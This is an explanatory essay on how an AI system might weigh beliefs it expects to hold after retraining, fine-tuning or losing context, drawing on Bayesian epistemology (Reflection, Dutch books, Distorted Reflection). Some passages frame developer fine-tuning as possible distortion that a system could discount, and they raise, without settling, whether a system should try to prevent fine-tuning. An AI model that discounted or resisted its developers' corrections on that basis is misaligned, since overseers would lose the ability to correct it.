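# How an AI system should reason about its own future beliefs when it is retrained, fine-tuned or loses context

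## What changes when an AI system is retrained or loses context

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, and on its context, the text it can currently read, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and its own notes. The weights change when developers train the model further, fine-tune it (train it briefly on a narrower body of material) or replace it with a new version. Text drops out of the context when a session ends or grows too long to fit.

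An AI system may be told in advance that it will be retrained or lose context. For example, its context might include a notice that next week's training will cover a disputed question, or that the first half of a conversation will be removed once the second half gets long enough. The system then has to decide how what it expects to believe after the change should affect what it believes now. The later belief can look like a better-informed opinion that the system should adopt early, or like the result of damage to its reasoning. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem since the 1980s. A short literature search in October 2026 found no accepted theory for AI systems that undergo retraining, though it may have missed one.

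### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1, so a credence of 0.6 in a hypothesis leaves 0.4 for its being false. Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences. Stengel-Eskin, Bansal and their co-authors (2024) propose reading them off a model's probabilities for the next word, and any talk of a system's credence assumes some interpretation of that kind.

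Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should set its new credence in H to its old credence in H given E. The Encyclopedia breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that E excludes to zero, then multiplies its remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, because E is true in all the remaining possibilities and so gives no reason to favour one over another.

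Suppose that a system's credence in H is 0.6, and that its developers are about to train it on the result of a test. The test reads positive with chance 0.8 if H is true and with chance 0.3 if H is false. Call this case A. It helps to picture a hundred equally likely ways the world could be. H is true in 60 of them, and the test reads positive in 48 of those 60. H is false in the other 40, and the test reads positive in 12 of those. A positive result therefore leaves 60 possibilities standing, and H is true in 48 of them:

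48 / 60 = 0.8

A negative result leaves the other 40, and H is true in 12 of them:

12 / 40 = 0.3

So the system's credence will end at either 0.8 or 0.3. (The same two figures also describe the test, but only by coincidence.) The case assumes that training changes the system's credence exactly as conditionalization would, which is a strong assumption for a real model.

### The average of one's later credences

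The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, with each one counted in proportion to its probability. A ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5, an amount it will never actually pay. In case A the test will read positive with probability 0.6, since 60 of the hundred possibilities contain a positive result. The expected value of the system's later credence is then

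0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6

which is the credence it already has. This is the martingale property: the expected value of one's future credence equals one's present credence. The name comes from the mathematics of fair games, where a player's expected fortune after the next round equals the fortune in hand.

The match between present credence and expected future credence holds in general. The credence in H after a given result, multiplied by the probability of that result, equals the present credence that H is true and the result occurs. Because one of the possible results must occur, these products add up to the present credence in H. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof and an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses about a process that yields successes and failures. On one hypothesis, the chance of success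 is exactly one half; on the other, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. The analyst starts out evenly split, sees five successes in a row, and moves to 16/19, or about 0.84, in favour of the open-ended hypothesis. A sixth success now has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that credence to about 0.90. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it to about 0.60. Before rounding, the average of these two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 16/19.

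The analyst is 80 percent sure of becoming more confident, but has no reason to become more confident yet. The unlikely fall would be about four times as large as the likely rise, so the expected change is zero. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a low probability of strong evidence one way must balance a high probability of weak evidence the other way. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper that uses the martingale property to measure how language models revise their beliefs, describes the property as meaning that the direction of an update should not be predictable from the starting belief. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the property only requires the expected change to be zero.

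Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection (1984) turns this arithmetic into a requirement that a reasoner's credence in H, given that its future credence in H will be r, be r. But the proof covers only future credences that the reasoner reaches by conditionalizing on results whose probabilities it has already taken into account. Nothing guarantees that training or loss of context will change an AI system's credences in this way.

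### Evidence held and evidence weighed

A reasoner's credence depends on the evidence it has and on how it weighs that evidence. For a language model it is tempting to say that the context holds the evidence and the weights do the weighing. That is only half right, because the weights also store what the model has picked up in training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from a news outlet on AI, equates a model's knowledge with a snapshot of its current weights and its learning with updates to them. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does nothing to the weights. (The philosophers who wrote about belief change had people in mind, so sorting model updates by their categories is an extrapolation.)

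Further training and fine-tuning can change both a model's evidence and how it responds to evidence. If a model is trained on a laboratory report, some of the report's content may get into the weights, which amounts to new evidence. The same training can also alter how the model responds to every other report it reads afterwards, and the weights don't store the two effects separately. Training can also remove evidence. Researchers call the sudden loss of older knowledge during new training catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer describes it as no less inevitable in modern language models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago. By contrast, Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that newer methods have nearly eliminated it in fine-tuning. The disagreement matters to a system facing training because its later credence might reflect new evidence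 added to all it has now, or new evidence that has replaced what it has now.

Losing context leaves the weights unchanged, so the system still weighs evidence the same way but no longer has the evidence that was dropped. The simplest mechanism is a sliding window, which keeps a fixed number of recent turns and drops the rest. Summarizing the history instead can cause "summarization drift", which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of memory designs, describes as the gradual loss of rare details as software repeatedly condenses its own summaries. Du gives the example of an agent (a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and pursue a task over many steps) with 50 user interactions a day. After a week, the history has been summarized at least three times, and a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly is the kind of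 detail that tends to be lost by the third summary.

A summary can also keep a conclusion but lose the evidence for it. In an example from Du, a user corrects a date format on three separate days, and the agent's memory condenses the corrections into a statement of the user's preference. The statement is useful, but a later reader cannot tell whether the user made three corrections or thirty.

In an intermediate case, information stays in the context but has less effect on the model. Models recall information from the middle of a long context less reliably than information near the beginning or end, and Du notes that adding material makes it harder for a model to focus on any one piece. A test result could stay in the context, with the weights unchanged, and still influence the model less than it did an hour earlier.

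When developers replace a model with a new version, the training data, the way the model weighs that data, and the context can all change at once. The new version has none of the old one's context unless someone passes the text along. It is not obvious whether the new version's beliefs are in any sense the old system's future beliefs, or simply a different system's beliefs.

### Memory and continual learning in 2026

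In 2026, much of an AI system's learning on the job happens in text, while its weights stay frozen. Du describes a pattern in which the software around a model writes records to a store, tidies the store, and reads parts of it back into the context when they seem relevant. The records may be raw logs, database entries, or lessons the model has drawn from its own failures. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, task completion was over 80 percent for an agent with active memory and roughly 45 percent for one that relied on a long context alone.

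In some designs, fixed rules determine what stays in the store, for instance by deleting records past a certain age. In others, the model chooses what to save and discard, and is sometimes trained to do so. A model that chooses has some influence over the evidence its later self will have. This carries a risk because, as Du warns, a single bad entry can pollute the store for many steps afterwards. Herd expects agents with such memory to accumulate beliefs as they work. Some will be mundane, such as which folder certain reports belong in. Others, such as the belief that "LLM agents are a type of person", could change how the agent behaves in general.

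Outsiders can't always tell whether a product's memory is stored as text or in the model's weights. After OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations in April 2025, the writer gwern argued in a comment under Herd's post that the system was retrieving text, because the model either recalled something from another session or didn't recall it at all, whereas a change to the weights should have produced vaguer, partial recall.

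Continual learning in the stricter sense means that deployment changes the model's weights. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reports the optimists' argument that labs may never need this, because if six months of work experience fits into a context window, nobody has to move it into the weights. Others are working on the weights directly. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Nested Learning, a Google method in which fast-changing parts of a network handle the immediate context while deep layers stay mostly fixed, and Hope, a prototype that uses it. In the article, IBM's Gabe Goodhart says that Google's results do not solve forgetting, and that a model that never stops learning could behave differently for different users.

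Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still assumes frozen weights and treats written reflection and memory as the practical way for agents to adapt. One paper's assumptions are weak evidence of what laboratories run internally. If they do reflect practice, a deployed system's weights change mostly in large batches, while it could lose context several times in an afternoon.

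### Whether the change depends on the truth

A system that wants to use its expected later credence in H as a guide needs to know whether the coming change depends on the truth of H. An evidence-driven change happens because of evidence bearing on H. In Case A, for example, a positive result is more likely if H is true, so learning that the system will end at 0.8 is evidence for H. A distorting change would happen whether or not H were true.

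Case B is the plainest example of distortion. The system again stands at 0.6. Its developers will fine-tune it on documents that assert H, they would use the same documents if H were false, and the system will end at 0.95. Its expected later credence is also 0.95, because there is only one way for things to go, and the foreseeable rise of 0.35 breaks the martingale property. Conditionalization would not have produced that rise. The documents assert H with probability 1 if H is true and with probability 1 if it is false, so the new credence works out as

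(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

A reasoner that considered why the documents were in its training data would not change its confidence in H. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) retells a similar human case from David Christensen, in which a drug makes people almost certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take the drug is no evidence that you can fly. Real training data will rarely be as clear-cut as case B, since developers usually choose documents partly because they think them accurate. The documents are then some evidence for H, though perhaps not enough to justify the full change in confidence.

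In case C, the system has read a positive result and has a credence of 0.8, but the result will drop out of its context. If no other record survives and the weights stay the same, its credence will return to 0.6. That credence will fit the remaining evidence, but the drop would happen whether or not H were true, so it still counts as a distorting change, and the system can predict it. Briggs gives a parallel from William Talbott. Someone eating spaghetti tonight expects to forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti at one dinner in ten. They will later have a credence of 0.1 that they ate spaghetti tonight, but that gives them no reason to doubt it now. Standard conditionalization does not allow for such a case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because under that rule anything one becomes certain of stays certain.

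Case D compares two instances of one model (running copies with the same weights) rather than an earlier and a later self. The instances have read results from separate runs of the test. The one that read a positive result has a credence of 0.8, and the one that read a negative result has a credence of 0.3. They weigh evidence in the same way, so they disagree only because they have read different results. The system in case A might also end up at either credence, but it will then have everything it had earlier plus one more result, whereas each instance in case D has a result that the other lacks.

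## The case for matching one's expected future credence

In case B, a system has a credence of 0.6 in H and knows that fine-tuning will take it to 0.95. Van Fraassen's principle of Reflection rules out that combination. Write P for the system's credences now and Q for its credences after the change. For every value r that the system thinks its later credence might take, the principle requires that

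P(H | Q(H) = r) = r

where the upright bar means "given". If the system supposes that it will later be 80 percent confident in H, then on that supposition it should be 80 percent confident already.

The martingale property follows quickly. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(H) is the sum, over all the possible values of r, of

P(H | Q(H) = r) × P(Q(H) = r)

Under Reflection, the first factor equals r, so P(H) is the sum of r × P(Q(H) = r) over all values of r, which is the expected value of the later credence.

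The derivation doesn't work in reverse. Suppose a system has credence 0.6 in H, and a fair coin unrelated to H will decide whether that credence becomes 0.7 or 0.5. Its expected later credence is 0.6, the same as its current one. But its credence in H, given that it will end at 0.7, is still 0.6, because the coin gives no evidence about H. So a system can match its expected later credence and still have no reason to adopt either of the possible ones. Random drift during training might work like this.

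Case A, where the developers train the system on a test result, satisfies the stronger condition. The system will end with a credence of 0.8 in H only if the result is positive, and its current credence in H given a positive result is 0.8. The same goes for 0.3 and a negative result.

### Selling cheap and buying back dear

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument used a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. In case B, the system has a credence of 0.6 in H, so it considers $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. It is willing to sell one to a bookmaker today at that price. After the fine-tuning, it thinks the ticket is worth $0.95 and buys it back for that amount. It no longer owes anything on the ticket, so it has lost $0.35 whether or not H is true.

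The same scheme fails in case A. The system would buy the ticket back for $0.80 with probability 0.6, losing $0.20, or for $0.30 with probability 0.4, gaining $0.30. These average to zero, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives an example with toys. A boy values one block at three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for a block now and buys them back next year for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks down. A year's fun with the extra block can't make up for the loss, because he would then have preferred the first swap, and by assumption he is indifferent to it. He also can't plan to refuse the second swap, since by then he will be indifferent to that one too.

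The coin-toss system requires a more elaborate Dutch book, like those in Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. The system sells the ticket for $0.60, but the sale is cancelled unless its later credence is 0.7. It also takes a side bet that wins $0.05 if its later credence is 0.7 and loses $0.05 if not. Both deals are fair by its present credences. If its credence ends at 0.7, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for $0.70, so the system loses $0.10 on the ticket and wins $0.05 on the side bet, for a net loss of $0.05. If its credence ends at 0.5, the ticket sale is cancelled and it loses the same amount on the side bet.

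Rescorla objects that this works only if the bookmaker knows which credence the system has reached. Say that the system is at 0.7, H is false, and the bookmaker wrongly believes that the system is at 0.5. No offer to sell the ticket back arrives, so the system keeps its $0.60, wins the side bet and finishes $0.65 up. People don't have infallible knowledge of one another's credences, or even of their own, and Rescorla concludes that someone who violates Reflection needn't face a sure loss. The bookmaker in case B has less to find out, because the later credence doesn't depend on a coin or a test. The loss is still only as certain as the prediction that fine-tuning will produce 0.95. (Philosophers also dispute whether a foreseeable loss proves irrationality in the first place.)

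By 1995 van Fraassen himself had stopped relying on these betting arguments. He thought they rested on a decision theory that might be too simple to apply widely, and that a debate about opinion shouldn't have to deal with that theory's problems. He still used the bets, but only to clarify the issue.

### Arguments that need no bookmaker

Van Fraassen replaced the bets with the example of a weather forecaster who says at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain the next day is 50 percent, then updates the figure overnight for the 8 a.m. news. Someone studies the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20 percent whatever the overnight data. A listener deciding tonight whether to take an umbrella tomorrow would normally treat the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but here it is sure to be too high. A forecaster who cares about the job would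 change the procedures on learning this, even with no money at stake.

Van Fraassen drew from the example the principle that one's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might later have. Case B violates this principle because the only possible later credence is 0.95. The coin-toss system also violates it, even though 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, because van Fraassen applied the principle to the expected value of any quantity, including bets. Suppose the system can agree to buy a ticket on H for $0.70, with the purchase cancelled unless its later credence is 0.7. After the coin toss, the system will value this deal at zero whichever way the coin lands, but it now values the deal at minus $0.05, which is outside that range. By the same reasoning, van Fraassen recovered the original formula for anyone whose credences are precise numbers and who will know what they are.

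Van Fraassen did not think that rational people must always conditionalize, and Reflection appealed to him partly because it requires less. A reasoner who does expect to conditionalize will also satisfy Reflection. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, associates this argument with Jonathan Weisberg. The reasoner must know its own credences and be certain that it will conditionalize on whichever of several mutually exclusive results occurs. It can then work out in advance what its credence in a hypothesis H would be after each result. Supposing that this credence will be 0.8 amounts to supposing that one of the results leading to 0.8 has occurred. Its current credence in H given any of those results is 0.8, so its current credence in H given that it will end at 0.8 must also be 0.8.

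This derivation requires the reasoner to be certain of its update rule. In case B the system isn't certain, because it expects fine-tuning to push it somewhere conditionalization would not. Huttegger also describes Kenny Easwaran's reading, on which the conditional credences are the reasoner's present plan, not a forecast of what it will do. A system could have an excellent plan for responding to evidence and still be sure that its developers will override it. On either reading, the reasoner must already be able to express the results. A model about to be trained on a subject whose concepts it lacks might not meet this requirement, though Huttegger doesn't discuss AI models.

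Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a shift from earlier credences to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection links the two.

Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, a book chapter, derives the principle in three ways, after restricting it to changes of belief that come from learning. The familiar derivation uses a Dutch book. Another treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and asks for estimates that are as accurate as possible. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. On that measure, the system with a credence of 0.6 in H expects an inaccuracy of

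0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

if it stays put. In case A it expects the test result to bring this down to 0.18. In case B it expects the move to 0.95 to raise it:

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

To see how Reflection follows from this, suppose the system's credence in H will end at r. Judged from the present, the most accurate credence for it to have in that case is its current credence in H given that it will end at r. So if the change will leave it with the most accurate credence, r must equal that conditional credence. *The Accuracy Dominance Argument for Conditionalization without the Additivity assumption* (2020), a blog post, also argues from accuracy, for the Weak Reflection Principle. It drops the usual assumption that a proposition learned with certainty must be true, which would help with a model whose training documents contain mistakes.

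Huttegger's remaining derivation begins with a theorem that a reasoner never expects to decide worse after conditionalizing on new information. Suppose the ticket on H costs $0.70. With its present credence of 0.6, the system would turn it down. In case A it does better to wait for the test result, because with probability 0.6 it will reach a credence of 0.8 and pay $0.70 for a ticket then worth $0.80. Waiting therefore has an expected value of $0.06. In case B the system will certainly buy the ticket after the fine-tuning, and by its present credences it will lose $0.10 on average. Huttegger proposes that all learning should be like conditionalization in that a reasoner never expects it to make their decisions worse. Reflection follows from this requirement, because if it fails for some later credence, we can find a price for a ticket valid only if the system reaches that credence, such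 that the later system's choice about the ticket looks wrong now.

These arguments count against the combination of the present credence and the expected later one, but they don't show that the present one should change. In case B, the system could make the two match by moving to 0.95 immediately, but by its own present estimate that would only make it less accurate sooner.

### Ulysses and the drug

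The standard objections are stories in which matching would be foolish. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses will sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He believes that steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but expects that once he hears the song, he will believe that doing so would bring him peace and happiness. If he followed Reflection, then assuming he will later be confident of this, he would be confident of it now. Instead, he has himself tied to the mast so that he can't act on the later belief.

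Christensen's example of a drug that makes people believe they can fly makes the same point. If the drug will leave someone 99 percent sure that they can fly, then under Reflection, a person who knows this must be 99 percent sure today, before taking it. Christensen called satisfying the principle in such cases "downright stupid", a remark that van Fraassen quotes.

Rescorla reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of examples like these. Its defenders often accept limits on it. Spohn (2023) holds that the later self deserves to be treated as an expert if it has learned something, and a later self that is exhausted, brainwashed or drugged may not have. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates it. On that view, Ulysses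 can rationally expect to be deceived, so long as he doesn't bring the deception on himself. Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes that the person regards as reasonable.

### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen rejected the amendment because he thought Reflection could stand as written if people were careful about what counted as a future opinion. Someone who expects to be dead next year has no future opinions to match, so the principle does not apply to them. In a case of disability, a person might imagine themselves repeating, with every sign of conviction, what a torturer dictates or a hypnotist has planted. Van Fraassen denied that they would be expressing their own opinions. The drug-taker's certainty about flying can be excluded for the same reason.

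The remaining cases are milder influences, such as tiredness, wine or infatuation. Van Fraassen's example is a scientist who rejects materialism in philosophy and whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in it. The scientist will have that deficiency for the next five years, so it seems they should predict a change of mind. Van Fraassen replies that how someone will manage their opinions is a question about their integrity, unlike whether their hair will turn grey. He says the scientist should answer that, having been warned, they will take care to change their mind about materialism only for good reasons.

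He denied that this was unrealistic. People whose chilblains ache before rain learn to forecast from the pain, and if the condition gets worse they start to require more pain before predicting rain. They don't let the first twinge pass automatically as their considered opinion. The scientist may likewise come to feel a pull towards materialism and discount it. If the deficiency destroys even the ability to discount, the scientist's later behaviour will be "a sad parody of epistemic activity", and the case becomes one of disability. So van Fraassen meets every alleged counterexample with a dilemma. Either the person can still manage their opinions and must commit to doing it properly, or they can't, and what they later come out with isn't their opinion. (He deals with forgetting mostly by holding that it leaves a vague opinion and not a definite low one.)

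Van Fraassen's reply rests on a view of credence that distinguishes expressing an opinion from reporting, as a fact about oneself, that one has it. He imagined someone answering a marriage proposal by saying that they fully intend to marry, and that statistics show such intentions lead to marriage in 78 percent of cases. That answer might be entirely true, but it would not count as accepting the proposal. He compared violations of Reflection to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying that it will rain tomorrow and that one doesn't believe it will. Such a statement could be true, but nobody can commit to both halves of it. On his account, a person's opinions satisfy Reflection because they carry the commitments that make the person a manager of opinion.

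Beardman (2013), in *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle*, agrees with the critics that a flawed later self has no special authority over present belief. In her view, the principle is about what people do when they avow a belief, and so about how they can endorse the believer they will become, not about whether that believer has authority.

Van Fraassen's wider position is called voluntarism. In *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, Kvanvig summarizes it as the view that people can be rational without following a rule for revising their beliefs, but that any such rule they do follow must be Bayesian. Kvanvig thinks van Fraassen's case against other rules is unsound. He also argues that voluntarism faces a fatal dilemma, because in everyday reasoning a new premise can overturn a conclusion that the old premises supported.

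The reply is weakest for cases in the middle of the range. Maher's main example is a drinker who is sure that ten drinks will make them overconfident, and who accepts that the overconfidence will be their own. Van Fraassen called this a fiction, because nobody is that sure what ten drinks will do and most people would class the result with the extreme cases anyway. But he conceded that his defence does not clearly answer some more realistic examples. He also allowed that a person might foresee giving in to irrationality, as someone might foresee cheating on their taxes, and he thought this was normally forgivable. He finally suggested that he and his critics might differ only over the word "rational". They agree about what Ulysses should believe while he is still on shore.

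### When others set the later beliefs

Van Fraassen's reply was about people, and he didn't argue that it applies to AI systems. The scientist can promise to take care over the next five years, but the system in case B seems to have nothing comparable to promise, because its developers choose the documents and run the fine-tuning, and it doesn't control the changes to its weights. If it announced that it would change its mind about H only for good reasons, it would be making a false prediction about its developers.

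That favours the other side of the dilemma, on which the system's later credence of 0.95 would be like the hypnotist's suggestion, something the system will output but not its own opinion. Reflection would then not apply, and the system could stay at 0.6 without incoherence. That seems the right result for case B, but the reasoning may prove too much. In case A, others also choose the training material and change the weights, yet the later credence is exactly what the evidence supports. Worse, the system's present credences also came from training that somebody else designed. If outside control were enough to disqualify an opinion, the system would have no opinions now, and Reflection would have nothing to apply to.

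The chilblains example suggests that a better place to draw the line is whether the believer can still correct for the influence. Sufferers don't choose their pain or the first expectation of rain that comes with it, but they can still correct for that expectation. A retrained model could do the same if it were able to read a note explaining that the documents would have asserted H in any case, and then lower its confidence accordingly. Its credence of 0.95 would then be only a first inclination, and its considered credence might return to about 0.6. The system could commit now to checking for such notes, provided that the commitment survived the fine-tuning. If the training also removed the ability or the tendency to make this correction, the case would fit van Fraassen's category of disability.

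Maher's rule transfers more easily to systems with some control over what happens to them. An agent that selects the records it will keep, or helps to choose its own training data, can change its own credences, and it can decline to make a change that it expects to distort them. A system without such a choice can't break the rule, because it doesn't make the change itself. Whether it should try to prevent the fine-tuning is a separate question about action, which can't be settled by a principle about credences.

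## Deferring only as far as the change tracks the truth

We can also distinguish case A from case B by how reliable the later self is. Several philosophers have treated a later self as another source of opinion, to be trusted only as far as it seems likely to be right.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. Someone who defers to her completely will have a credence of 0.6 in rain, given that hers is 0.6. Adapting a term from Haim Gaifman, Elga calls an advisor an expert for a reasoner if the reasoner defers in this way whatever the advisor's credences turn out to be:

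P(H | the advisor's credence in H is r) = r

Put one's later self in the advisor's place and this becomes van Fraassen's Reflection. (Spohn argues that his own generalized reflection principle, which also deals with forgetting, is not a special case of the expert principle.)

Complete deference involves trusting both the forecaster's information and her judgment. If she has excellent data but is drunk, Elga would defer to her only partly. *Containing Multitudes* (Evnine 2019) has an example closer to case B. We usually come to share an expert's belief when we learn of it, but not if we also learn that a rival hypnotized the expert into believing it. The expert may still deserve our trust on other matters.

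Elga thinks it is rarely right to defer completely, even to a sober weather forecaster. If she is confident that it will snow tomorrow, he will believe her, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain of their ability to recognize one.

### Correcting for expected distortion

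Under Briggs's principle of Qualified Reflection, a reasoner must satisfy Reflection, and so defer completely to its later self, if it is certain that it will respond to any evidence it gets according to its present conditional credences and that whatever it comes to accept as evidence will be true. The argument for this principle is close to Weisberg's derivation of Reflection.

A reasoner with the slightest suspicion that it will fail to conditionalize gets no advice from Qualified Reflection. For such reasoners Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

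P(H | Q(H) = r) = r − D_r

As before, P stands for the present credences and Q for the later ones. D_r is the amount by which the reasoner expects r to exceed what its evidence will support, supposing that it ends at r. To work it out, list the situations in which the reasoner would end at r, one for each body of evidence it might have by then, and call each of them W. Then

D_r = the sum, over every W, of [r − P(H | W)] × P(W) / P(Q(H) = r)

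The square brackets contain the overshoot in one situation, which is r minus the reasoner's present credence in H given that situation. The rest of the expression is the probability of the situation, given that the reasoner ends at r. So D_r is the average overshoot, weighted by these probabilities. It is negative if the reasoner expects to end up underconfident, and Reflection holds where it is zero.

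The proof takes a few lines. Multiply out the brackets and look first at the terms containing r. These add up to r, because the situations between them cover every way of ending there. In the other terms, P(H | W) × P(W) is the probability that H is true and W obtains. Adding these up gives the probability that H is true and the reasoner ends at r, and dividing by P(Q(H) = r) turns that into P(H | Q(H) = r). Hence

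D_r = r − P(H | Q(H) = r)

and subtracting D_r from r gives P(H | Q(H) = r), as claimed. No reasoner whose credences obey the probability axioms can violate the principle, because it is an identity. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is also a plain consequence of the axioms and is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into parts that are easier.

Suppose someone will take a drug that leaves them 99 percent sure they can fly. If no evidence they might get would support that confidence, D_r is 0.99 minus their present credence that they can fly. Under Distorted Reflection, they therefore keep their present credence when they learn that they will take the drug.

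In an example that Briggs takes from Maher, you should defer only partly to your future belief. Your friend Persi, a magician, is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he guessed right and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrong. So D_r for a credence of 1 is 0.05, and your current credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95. Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but that you won't take this into account. You now overshoot by 0.5 in the tenth of cases where he talks faster and by nothing in the rest, so the average is still 0.05.

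The correction for distortion doesn't let a reasoner discount evidence it expects to receive just because it dislikes the conclusion. Luc Bovens imagined a small-town scientist who seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Briggs argues that the scientist shouldn't wait for the contrary evidence before changing their mind. If the scientist expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, there is no distortion to subtract. Given that the scientist's credence will fall to 0.01, it should already be 0.01. By the same reasoning, a system that expects its next training run to contain sound results against H can't justify keeping its current confidence in H on the grounds that the change will come from retraining.

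### When the developers may have checked the documents

In case B, the developers would use the same documents whether or not H were true. Suppose the system isn't sure of this. It thinks there is a 0.75 probability that the developers checked the documents, in which case the documents assert H if H is true and deny it if H is false. It thinks there is a 0.25 probability that the documents assert H regardless. Its credence in H is 0.6 on either supposition and will end at 0.95 if the documents assert H.

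Picture a hundred equally likely possibilities again. H is true in 60 of them, and the documents assert it in all 60. H is false in the other 40, and the documents assert it in the quarter of those where nobody checked, which makes 10. The documents therefore assert H in 70 possibilities, and H is true in 60 of the 70:

0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86

That is what the system's present credence in H should be, given that it will end at 0.95. The expected distortion is the remaining 0.09. We can get the same figure from the formula for D_r by splitting the 70 possibilities according to whether the developers checked. In 45 of them they did, so H is certainly true and a credence of 0.95 is 0.05 too low. In the other 25 they didn't, and 0.95 is 0.35 too high:

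(45 × −0.05 + 25 × 0.35) / 70 ≈ 0.09

The system shouldn't move to 0.86 yet, because it doesn't know what the documents assert. In the other 30 possibilities they correctly deny H, so the average over all hundred is still 0.6. If a developer tells it today that the documents assert H, and it learns nothing else, it should move to 0.86 then. The further rise to 0.95 would be distortion.

If c is the probability that the developers checked, the general formula is

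P(H | Q(H) = 0.95) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − c))

| Probability that the developers checked | Present credence in H, given a later 0.95 | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The bottom row is the original case B, with no deference. Reflection holds only when c is about 0.92. Above that, the system should expect its later self to be slightly too cautious. The first doubts about the checking lower the credence the most. Reducing c from 1 to 0.75 lowers it by 0.14, while reducing c from 0.25 to 0 lowers it by only 0.07.

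The starting credence matters as well. Suppose c is still 0.75, but H is something outlandish that the system gives a credence of 0.001. Even if the system knows that its credence in H will end at 0.95, its credence now should be only about 0.004. Elga makes this point with his eggplant example. When a source that is usually right reports something incredible, it can still be far more likely to be wrong than to have discovered something true.

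Training can also change how a system weighs evidence. The closest example in Briggs is an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university whose professors all hold that people may choose what to believe, and who expects to leave 90 percent sure that God exists. If the agnostic thinks the university would ruin their judgment, they should not defer to that expected belief, just as the drug-taker should not defer to theirs. If they think it would make them sensitive to a kind of evidence they now miss, and that they would still conditionalize properly, they should defer. If they expect some of each, or don't know which to expect, they should defer partly, as in the Persi case. A system could treat an unfamiliar fine-tuning run in the same way, though Briggs was writing about people.

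### What a sure loss proves

A system that corrects for distortion will violate Reflection, so it still has to answer the Dutch book argument. In case B it sold a ticket on H for $0.60 and bought it back for $0.95. One response, which Briggs attributes to Christensen, is that bets made at different times prove nothing, because believing something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this response goes too far, because people can't plan or reason from one day to the next unless their earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of two strangers. It would also rule out the main betting argument for conditionalization, which uses bets made at different times too.

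Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a proposition and its negation is incoherent, because the two can't both be true. Someone who believes that they have a pair of contradictory beliefs is only self-doubting. They must be wrong about something, but their belief about themselves may be true and supported by good evidence.

To tell the two apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and looks at how they would pay out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the bettor has different beliefs. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that a ball is red, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.8 that it is one or the other. They will pay $0.80 for a ticket on "red or blue" and sell separate tickets on red and on blue for $0.60 in total. The payouts cancel, so the bettor loses $0.20 whatever colour the ball is and whatever anyone believes about it, which shows that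 the credences are incoherent.

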